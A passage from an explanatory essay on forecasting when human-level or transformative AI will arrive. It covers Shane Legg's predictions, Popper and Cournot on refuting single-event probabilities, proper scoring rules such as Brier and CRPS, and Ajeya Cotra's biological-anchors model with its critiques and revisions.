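At the end of 2011 Legg added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, or by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, essentially all of it learnt rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones.

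By the deadline, researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities separately, but apparently nobody had combined them. The best-known candidate for a combined system is Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022 in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). Gato is a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

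Gato had at least basic vision, movement and language, but it did not process sound. People disagreed about whether it could solve novel problems. A commenter in the online discussion *Gato as the dawn of early AGI* compared it to a cloud drive full of specialised models, where writing a prompt is like picking a file. For a new task, the user still had to fine-tune the network (train it further on examples), whereas even a weak AGI would know how to do that itself.

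In another discussion, *A generalist agent new DeepMind publication*, one participant said that Gato only mimicked its training data and could not work out what would happen if it acted differently. Another asked why so much practice at predicting the next step hadn't already taught it to do this.

Legg's prediction can fairly be graded as at least two and a half years too early, with Gato as a partial match. Some readers have defended him by suggesting that a determined team could have built a qualifying system in 2019, which may be true, but he predicted that he would *see* one.

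Legg never said how long after a proto-AGI he expected human-level AI, so the delay doesn't tell us how far to shift his main forecast. Asked in the questionnaire for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that learns a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfers its understanding between them. He said only that "we'll be getting close" at that point.

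### Minimal AGI by 2028

In December 2025, on the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Legg said he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and pointed listeners to his blog from 2009. He had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came, but at the end of 2025, the year he had considered most likely, Legg himself said it had not arrived.

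Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. In Legg's test, the system would first have to match typical human performance on every task in a collection of perhaps thousands. It would then fail if a team with full access to its internals, working for a month or more, found any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't. "Full AGI" would be able to do everything human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

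The target has been stable since at least 2023, when Legg gave Patel nearly the same definition and a similar test, calling the result simply "AGI". It is less clear that the 2009 forecast had the same target, because the post refers to "roughly human level AGI" without defining it. Minimal AGI is a natural reading, but someone in 2009 could just as well have expected human level to include the work of the best scientists. On the second reading, the date by which Legg gives AGI a 50% chance has slipped to around 2031 to 2034. The 2011 log-normal gave AGI a 74% to 85% chance of arriving by then.

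The year 2028 was the mean in Legg's 2009 post and the median in the questionnaire, and he now quotes it as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. But in an early 2022 interview, excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), he said he had always felt that the chance was about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish". He added that if AGI didn't come within a decade, it might take three decades.

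In December 2025, Legg still gave 2028 as his even-odds date for AGI. Even if the target was the same, his forecast had changed. The 2011 log-normal put 43% of its probability before the end of 2025. Once those years had passed without AGI, the same curve implied only about a 35% chance by the end of 2028, and its median moved to the middle of 2030. Legg's 50% was therefore more optimistic than his old curve, and the progress of language models is a good reason for that.

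## Whether a probability for a single event can be proved wrong

Legg's 2011 curve gave AGI a 43% chance of arriving before the end of 2025. AGI did not arrive, but neither outcome would have contradicted the forecast. The philosopher Karl Popper described the general problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. He held that a scientific hypothesis has to rule out some possible observation, so that people can find out if it is false. A probability strictly between 0 and 1 for a single event doesn't meet this requirement, because it is compatible with both outcomes.

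Popper's example was a coin that someone believes to be fair but keeps landing heads. In practice everyone will soon give up the belief. But a fair coin has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of landing heads a hundred times in a row, and such a run will probably turn up in a long enough series of tosses. So no finite record of tosses can logically contradict the claim that the chance of heads is one half. Popper saw this as a serious threat to his account of science, because physicists use probabilities constantly and usually know when to reject one.

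### Treating the improbable as forbidden

Popper answered with a methodological rule that scientists should neglect extreme improbabilities and never explain an effect they can reproduce at will as a series of accidents. For example, the pressure of a gas comes from the collisions of an enormous number of molecules, and a measurable departure from the predicted pressure is so improbable that it hardly matters exactly where physicists set the threshold for neglecting it. Popper accepted that the molecules might all gather briefly in one part of the container. But a physicist who saw this happen once could not repeat it, and so could not tell it from an observational error. If physicists could produce the departure repeatedly, they would have to reject the probability they had assigned to it.

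This rule helps little with human-level AI, because its first arrival would be a single event and the probabilities in most timeline forecasts are far from extreme. Popper treated the probability of a single event as shorthand for a frequency in a series of similar events, and thought that people could test only the frequency. He pointed out that a man's chance of dying within a given period depends on whether one counts him with his age group or with his occupation. This problem is worse for human-level AI. One could count it among the many technologies that enthusiasts promised too early, or as the next in a series of abilities that computers have recently gained, and these choices suggest very different probabilities.

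A related rule, named after the 19th-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, does apply to single events. *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* describes it as the principle that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. In the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's version, quoted in *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), one can be practically certain of this when the experiment takes place only once. People have to choose the event beforehand because, as *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out, events of very small probability happen all the time. If a forecaster gives AI a 4% chance of arriving in a particular year, the chance for any one day of that year is about 1 in 9,000. If AI does arrive that year, it will arrive on one of those days, and the day's low probability will not be evidence against the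 forecast.

To apply Cournot's principle to a timeline forecast, people could agree on a threshold, say 1%, and find the year when the forecaster's probability that AI has still not arrived falls below it. On a log-normal curve close to Legg's 2011 questionnaire answers, that probability falls to 1% in about 2092 and to a stricter threshold of 0.1% in about 2146. On the narrower curve that Legg published the same year, it falls to 1% in about 2048.

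So waiting can refute a timeline forecast in this practical sense, but it takes longest for the forecasts with the widest spread. It can never refute a forecast that gives more than a 1% chance that human-level AI never arrives. The arrival of human-level AI would refute some forecasts sooner, because they had given it less than a 1% chance of arriving by that date.

### Grading forecasts instead of refuting them

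The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought there was nothing to refute, because he rejected the idea that events have objective probabilities and treated a probability as part of a person's description of the world. The statistician Philip Dawid writes in his slides for the 2018 lecture that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes". De Finetti allowed that one forecaster could be better than another (Dawid, in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*), and he wanted people to compare forecasts with what actually happened.

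The comparison needs a scoring rule, which turns a probability and an outcome into a grade. One obvious rule, which penalizes forecasters by the distance between the two, encourages them to exaggerate. Under this rule, someone who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, but would expect only 0.3 if they said 100%.

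Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted to prevent this kind of gaming. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the effect of a forecast on their score than to analyse the weather. Brier's solution was to square the distance. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give for a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

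$$(p-y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the term before it is smallest when $p=q$. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating their honest probability, which makes the rule proper.

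The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The penalty for saying 70% is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not, using natural logarithms. The expected penalty and its slope are

$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p),\qquad \frac{dL}{dp}=\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p<q$ and positive when $p>q$, so the penalty is again smallest at $p=q$. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the general idea of propriety to the same work by Good.

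The Brier and logarithmic rules penalize overconfidence very differently. If someone gives an event zero probability and it happens, they get a Brier score of 1, and later accurate forecasts can improve their average. Their logarithmic penalty is infinite, so their average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

For a forecast of a date, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole cumulative distribution. If AI arrives at time $y$, the score is

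$$\text{CRPS}=\int\bigl(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dt,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}$ is 0 before arrival and 1 afterwards. At each moment this is the Brier score for the question "Has AI arrived yet?", and the integral adds those scores up over time. The result comes out in years. Someone certain that AI will arrive in mid-2040 scores 0 if it does and 10 if it arrives in mid-2050. Someone who spreads the probability evenly between mid-2030 and mid-2050 scores 1.7 in the one case and 6.7 in the other. Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS gives some credit for a near miss.

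The continuous ranked probability score is awkward to use for forecasts that allow for human-level AI never arriving. Waghmare and Ziegel define the score for distributions with a finite mean, and any chance of never makes the mean infinite. If a forecaster puts 20% on never and AI then arrives, the forecast's cumulative probability stays at least 20 percentage points too low in every later year, so the penalty grows without limit. The usual kind of fix is to stop the score's integral at a year chosen before anyone knows the outcome, such as 2100.

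Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules may rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Why calibration needs many forecasts

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, but a single score depends on luck. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 90% chance will get a Brier score of 0.81 one time in ten, when the event doesn't happen. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, has no useful meaning for one forecast, because the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%.

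Small collections of forecasts don't help much. If someone correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 70% probability, there is still a 15% chance that five or fewer will happen. Telling a true probability of 70% from one of 60% takes roughly 85 forecasts, all giving the same probability.

Brier had 85 rain forecasts, divided into five groups. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had given rain less than a 20% chance, but only 50% of the time when the forecaster had given it 80% or more. Clearly, the forecasts contained information, but the highest probabilities were too high. People can learn this about weather forecasters within months, and the forecasters can then correct themselves.

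Good calibration isn't enough by itself. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have distinguished wet days from dry ones. On Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, those forecasts would have scored 0.42, worse than the 0.19 scored by the real ones. Gneiting and Raftery say the goal is to make the probabilities as concentrated, or "sharp", as possible while keeping them calibrated.

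A timeline forecast gives the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by each year, but one arrival date settles all of these predictions. If it arrives in 2027, the answers for 2030, 2040 and 2050 are all yes. Surveying a thousand researchers doesn't help, because their forecasts all concern the same outcome. To build a calibration record, forecasters have to predict many smaller events, including near-term AI milestones, and hope that skill on those carries over.

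### Scoring a date before it comes

People can start to compare two timeline forecasts before AI arrives, because every year without it is an outcome to which both forecasters gave a probability. Give each forecaster a starting weight, or standing, of 1. At the end of each year without arrival, multiply the standing by the probability the forecaster gave to no arrival in that year, assuming none earlier. If $S(t)=1-F(t)$ is the probability of no arrival by time $t$, the yearly factors are

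$$\frac{S(1)}{S(0)}\times\frac{S(2)}{S(1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{S(t)}{S(t-1)}=S(t),$$

since $S(0)=1$. The intermediate terms cancel, so a forecaster's standing is simply the probability originally given to a wait at least this long.

The table compares Legg's questionnaire answers, which gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, with an invented forecast from the same year that gave it a 10% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2080. Both forecasts start from zero in 2011 and follow straight lines between the points, and "by 2018" means by the start of that year. Some people dispute whether human-level AI has already arrived. The table assumes that it has not, and shows how further waiting would affect the comparison.

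| No arrival by the end of | Legg's standing | Rival's standing | Ratio in the rival's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.90 | 0.976 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 0.74 | 0.962 | 1.30 |
| 2026 | 0.54 | 0.945 | 1.75 |
| 2039 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| 2049 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |

Sixteen years without human-level AI favour the rival's forecast over Legg's by only 1.75 to 1. Someone who initially thought Legg's forecast twice as credible should still slightly prefer it. The year 2026 alone changed the ratio by about 7%. If "by 2018" means the end of 2018 instead, Legg's standing at the end of 2026 is 0.58 and the ratio is about 1.6.

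Arrival would be much stronger evidence than the wait so far. Legg's answers imply a 4% chance of arrival during 2027, and the rival's imply about 0.34%, so arrival in that year would favour Legg by about 12 to 1. This ratio already accounts for the years without arrival, which favour the rival by 1.75 to 1. Given no arrival before 2027, Legg's chance for the year is 7.4% and the rival's is 0.37%, a ratio of about 20 to 1, and dividing by 1.75 gives roughly 12. Replacing the straight lines with log-normal curves through the same points would give about 1.8 to 1 for the wait and 9 to 1 for arrival, so using straight lines doesn't affect the result much.

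These ratios are the logarithmic score in another form. At the end of 2026, the two forecasters' logarithmic penalties differ by 0.56, which is the natural logarithm of 1.75.

The same method can grade a forecaster who changes their mind, using the latest forecast to set the factor for each new year. In December 2025, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. If the chance is the same in each year from 2026 to 2028, it is about 21% a year, so each year without AGI multiplies the new forecast's standing by 0.79. Legg's old questionnaire answers gave a factor of 0.93 for 2026, a smaller reduction, so the new forecast is much easier to test.

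Grading forecasts of rare events on the way to human-level AI can favor the wrong forecasters for years. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Forecasters who say roughly 0% will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%, until the catastrophe happens. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the yearly Brier scores add up to 1.00 for those who said exactly 0% and 0.98 for those who said 2%, almost a tie. Their total logarithmic penalties are infinite and 4.9, respectively. Someone who predicts every December that human-level AI will not arrive next year can build up an excellent record in the same way, but that record is little evidence of whether they would see the arrival coming.

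The comparison also covers only the forecasters who take part. The rival's lead over Legg doesn't make the rival's forecast good, and a third person might beat both. Sempere suspects this is a real problem for AI forecasting, because updating on evidence works only if the correct hypothesis is among those considered from the start, and observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models.

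### What waiting can do for "never"

The same arithmetic applies to the chance of never. Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability $n$ that human-level AI will never arrive, and $F(t)$ is the curve for its arrival date if it does. After a wait until time $t$, the chance of never becomes

$$\frac{n}{n+(1-n)(1-F(t))}.$$

If $n$ is 20% and the other 80% follows Legg's questionnaire answers, the probability that human-level AI never arrives starts at 20%. It rises to 32% if human-level AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, and to 71% if it has not arrived by the end of 2049. The probability keeps rising as long as it has not arrived, but cannot reach 100% while the curve leaves any probability for a later date.

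Waiting without seeing human-level AI raises the probability that it will never arrive, by an amount that depends on how early the forecaster expected it. Someone who expected no human-level AI before 2080 would learn almost nothing from its absence in the 2030s. With the rival's curve in place of Legg's, a 20% probability that it never arrives rises only to 21% by the end of 2026 and 24% by the end of 2049.

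If Legg's answers had included a 20% chance that human-level AI never arrives, the probability they gave to its not arriving by the end of 2026 would have been 0.63 instead of 0.54, a relative increase of 17%. This is weak evidence for including that chance. The record so far does not justify either the forecasters who give "never" little or no probability or their critics.

Popper's analysis explains why the two sides are in such different positions. "Human-level AI will arrive some day" sets no time limit, so an arrival would prove it right, but no wait could prove it wrong. The reverse is true of "human-level AI will never arrive". A single arrival would strictly refute a forecast that gives "never" a probability of 100%, and would reduce the forecaster's standing to zero, because the forecast gave arrival a probability of zero.

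### The record of long-range forecasts

The arrival of AI provides only one outcome, but the record of long-range forecasts on other subjects might show how far to trust forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports Muehlhauser's 2019 search for such a record among forecasts at least ten years ahead. It mainly found that there was very little to learn from them.

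Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Precise forecasts could be easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but some were still hard. The two sources for checking a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000 disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

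Most forecasters had given no probabilities, so it is impossible to say whether getting half of the forecasts right was good or bad. Words are a poor substitute for probabilities. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. The forecasts also usually could not be compared with those of a simple method, such as extending a trend in a straight line, so a high success rate might only mean that the forecasters had chosen easy questions. They had little reason to try hard, because even in the most prominent exercises nobody involved seems to have checked the forecasts afterwards.

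Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. The same mistake could easily affect the grading of "AI will be able to do this by 2030" if AI could already do it in 2025.

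The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts of politics and economics with precise questions and numerical probabilities. He later wrote that the accuracy of the experts had "declined toward chance five years out". The scores that Muehlhauser took from Tetlock's 2005 book show a gentler decline. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the gap was about 16 points. The experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes for the shorter forecasts and 13% for the longer ones. The decline was small, but accuracy was already low for the shorter forecasts, and even the longer ones covered a much shorter period than most AI timelines. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005,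 and none of the 25-year ones.

Tetlock's later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used questions that closed within six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer, while the "superforecasters", the participants with the best records, still did substantially better. Superforecasters were also about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but a decline over ten years can't be measured with one-year questions.

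The 25-year forecasts have since come due, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. According to Sempere, the experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere in effect considers "not terrible". But if the score uses the 0-to-1 scale, someone could get 0.07 on events that happen about 8% of the time just by saying 8% every time. Tetlock's 25-year questions included whether national borders would change and whether states would acquire nuclear weapons, and in most countries over most periods neither happens. A good score on slow-moving questions counts in favour of long-range forecasting, but it is less relevant to a technology that people expect to bring rapid change.

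Reviews of individual futurists' predictions reach different conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, described their record as "fine". Dan Luu found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, generally did badly. Those who knew a subject in detail and habitually studied their own mistakes did better. This counts somewhat against the early forecasts based on computing power, although Moravec, who built robots, did have detailed knowledge.

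Sempere adds several reasons why AI may be harder to forecast than politics. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, but they can do this very few times for a question about 2045. Expecting things to change more slowly than people think is their most useful habit on short-term questions, but it may mislead them over decades. People with good short-term records also disagree with each other about AI. Samotsvety's members expect it to transform technology more than do the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose for a study of existential risk.

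What counts as human-level AI is also unclear. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to Sempere's list, knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" precise enough to forecast. Muehlhauser describes one way around vague wording: naming a judge or panel in advance and forecasting what they will decide. The Forecasting Research Institute does this when it asks whether most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The forecaster then has to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology, and allow for the chance that some judges can't or won't answer.

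Rewards may fail to encourage accurate forecasts in the cases that matter most. If advanced AI makes everyone immensely rich, a prize for having predicted it is worth little, and if AI kills everyone, nobody can collect the prize. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore lean towards predicting that neither will happen. Organisers can avoid the long wait by asking one group what another will predict a year from now, but this tests only how well people predict opinions. Sempere still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways people have tried to anticipate AI, such as books of abstract argument, online discussion and deference to well-known intellectuals.

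## Cotra's 2020 forecast from the computing power of the brain

When forecasters calculate a date from measurable inputs, other people can check the inputs long before they can check the date. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to forecast AI this way in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She released the report as a draft, and the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

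Cotra forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. Epoch AI's summary of her report describes TAI as a single trained model that, once people run many copies of it, changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind world economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. She treated better algorithms and more hardware as substitutes, so her forecast has no separate date for finding the algorithms.

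### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's last figure and a hundredth of Bostrom's high one. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times more, about 10¹⁶, because the designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. The model would use this much computation per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when the data is text.

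Moravec and Bostrom had compared the brain with a computer that *runs* a mind. Cotra wanted the cost of *training* one, which is far larger. For an ordinary neural network she used

$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}.$$

Here $F$ is the computation per subjective second, $P$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to set them. Judging by networks of the time, a model of this speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. With $\alpha$ near 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

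The remaining term, $H$, is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This feedback is almost immediate when a model is learning to predict the next word, but might take months when it is learning to run a business. Cotra thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, which gave three of her six "anchors".

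The genome anchor assumes the same running speed, a long horizon, and only as many parameters as there are bytes in the human genome. The last two anchors don't use the formula. One starts from the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32, which is about 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because AI systems learn from far more data than people do. For example, OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on about a hundred lifetimes of reading.

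The other covers all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any given time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
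| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% |

Each median comes from a wide distribution. Cotra cut off the low ends, reasoning that if a few million dollars' worth of computation were enough, some company would already have built TAI. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount DeepMind had used to train the StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of values up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

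Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She considered the long-horizon network a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it, or something that needed less computation, would work. She could see someone putting the chance at one third, but not much lower.

### The year the money suffices

Three trends determine when the required training run becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit.

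Under the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it reaches one thousandth of its 2020 value. Cotra expected a dollar to buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. The remaining calculation here assumes that US GDP starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP required | Shortfall |
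|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ | 13 million times |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² | 100,000 times |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² | 800 times |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 6 times |
| 2044 | $430 billion | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ | none |

Someone who fully accepted this anchor would therefore give TAI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2044, or somewhat later if the trends flattened gradually before reaching their ceilings. By 2044 algorithms have reached their limit and spending can grow only as fast as the economy, so under an anchor with a much larger requirement, the date depends mainly on how fast chips get cheaper.

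Cotra repeated the comparison for every anchor and every year. If $R_i$ is the uncertain requirement under anchor $i$, $A_i(t)$ the gain from algorithms since 2020, $C(t)$ the affordable FLOP and $w_i$ the weight, the probability for year $t$ is

$$P(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\Pr\bigl(R_i\le A_i(t)\,C(t)\bigr).$$

The result was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050. Strictly, these are chances that the computation will be affordable. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language summary on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says readers can roughly treat them as chances that TAI exists. Cotra thought this would overstate the chance of TAI in the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation might intervene, and understate it in the later years, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

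The forecast depends heavily on its inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's best guess gave an 18% chance by 2036, while her conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. The probabilities by 2100 were closer together, at 80%, 60% and 90% respectively.

### The 10% beyond evolution

Cotra gave a 10% chance that training TAI with 2020 methods would take more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. She argued that this probability should be small because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. By her figures, all of AlphaStar's training took less computation than one second of evolutionary history. Engineers can also improve on natural selection, for instance by giving cleaner feedback than survival does.

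Cotra's last argument was that sceptical experts had little basis for being confident that a training run the size of the evolution anchor would fail. The anchor is almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could afford in 2020, and few experts had ever considered a run that large. She considered a 25% probability of failure defensible, but did not see how anyone would defend 50%.

This 10% applies to a claim about how much computation one set of methods would need, not to the chance that TAI never arrives. Even if the claim is true, a new design could require much less computation. For the timeline, Cotra assumed that TAI would not arrive this century if the claim is true, an assumption she called "somewhat conservative". The calculation stops at 2100, so it gives no probability for later years.

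The 10% also accounts for less than half of the 22% chance that TAI has not arrived by 2100. The other 12 points come from cases in which one of the anchors is right but nobody can yet afford the training run. Leaving out the 10% would move the median only from 2052 to just before 2050, because the chance of TAI by 2050 is 47 ÷ 90, or 52%, if one of the anchors is right. The model leaves out events that could prevent TAI from arriving, such as a war that ended AI research.

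### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a fact about biology and does not reveal when researchers will discover how to build a mind. He expected some change of paradigm that no smooth curve of "algorithmic progress" could represent, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could in 1920.

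Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Yudkowsky did reluctantly offer a biological comparison. He thought the computation needed for training lay between that of a human childhood and that of the whole of evolution, and that new paradigms would move AI towards the childhood end. Cotra's numbers put that range at 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the pace used in the worked example for the years before 2040, effective compute takes about forty years to grow from the lower figure to the higher, so the comparison alone does little to narrow the date.

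Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique targeted assumptions about how people would develop TAI that the report explicitly did not make. He expanded on this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised. On this reading, Cotra estimated when one brute-force route to TAI would become feasible. If training an enormous network would work by 2050, a cleverer method could only make TAI arrive sooner, so 2050 is a soft upper limit.

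The limit holds only if the brute-force route works, so it depends on the 90% claim. Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, so he and Karnofsky disagreed more about whether the median meant anything than about whether 2050 was too late. Karnofsky's defence gives up some of that meaning, because an upper limit is different from a year by which AI has even odds of arriving.

Alexander returned to the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He saw no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described since 2020. The nearest candidate, around 2024, was letting models compute for longer before they answer. But Yudkowsky had also argued that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better first, and Alexander called this "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky should get only modest credit for it, since anyone who predicted an earlier date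 for any reason would deserve the same.

Another blogger, Nostalgebraist, had complained that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Nostalgebraist also briefly noted that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, a criticism that turned out to be more important.

### The revision of 2022 and the superforecasters

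In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. According to Epoch AI, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would reach it. Epoch's table gives the revised forecast as 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 and 97% by 2100. The 97% probably comes from a curve that Epoch fitted to fill in the rest of a forecast when the forecaster had stated only a few points. That curve always rises to 100%, so the figure should not be taken to mean that Cotra had lost nearly all her doubt about this century.

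Cotra also raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 about tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. She did so because a newer Nvidia chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid only a third to half of the rental price, and programmers were using about half of a chip's capacity instead of a third. In the worked example, a tenfold gain moves the date only from 2044 to about 2040. She had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, which moves the date later. The other two changes therefore probably explain most of the ten-year shift.

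At about the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute was running a tournament on existential risk that asked superforecasters about some of the same quantities. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her anchors unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
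| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Better algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median for TAI | about 2050 | about 2090 |

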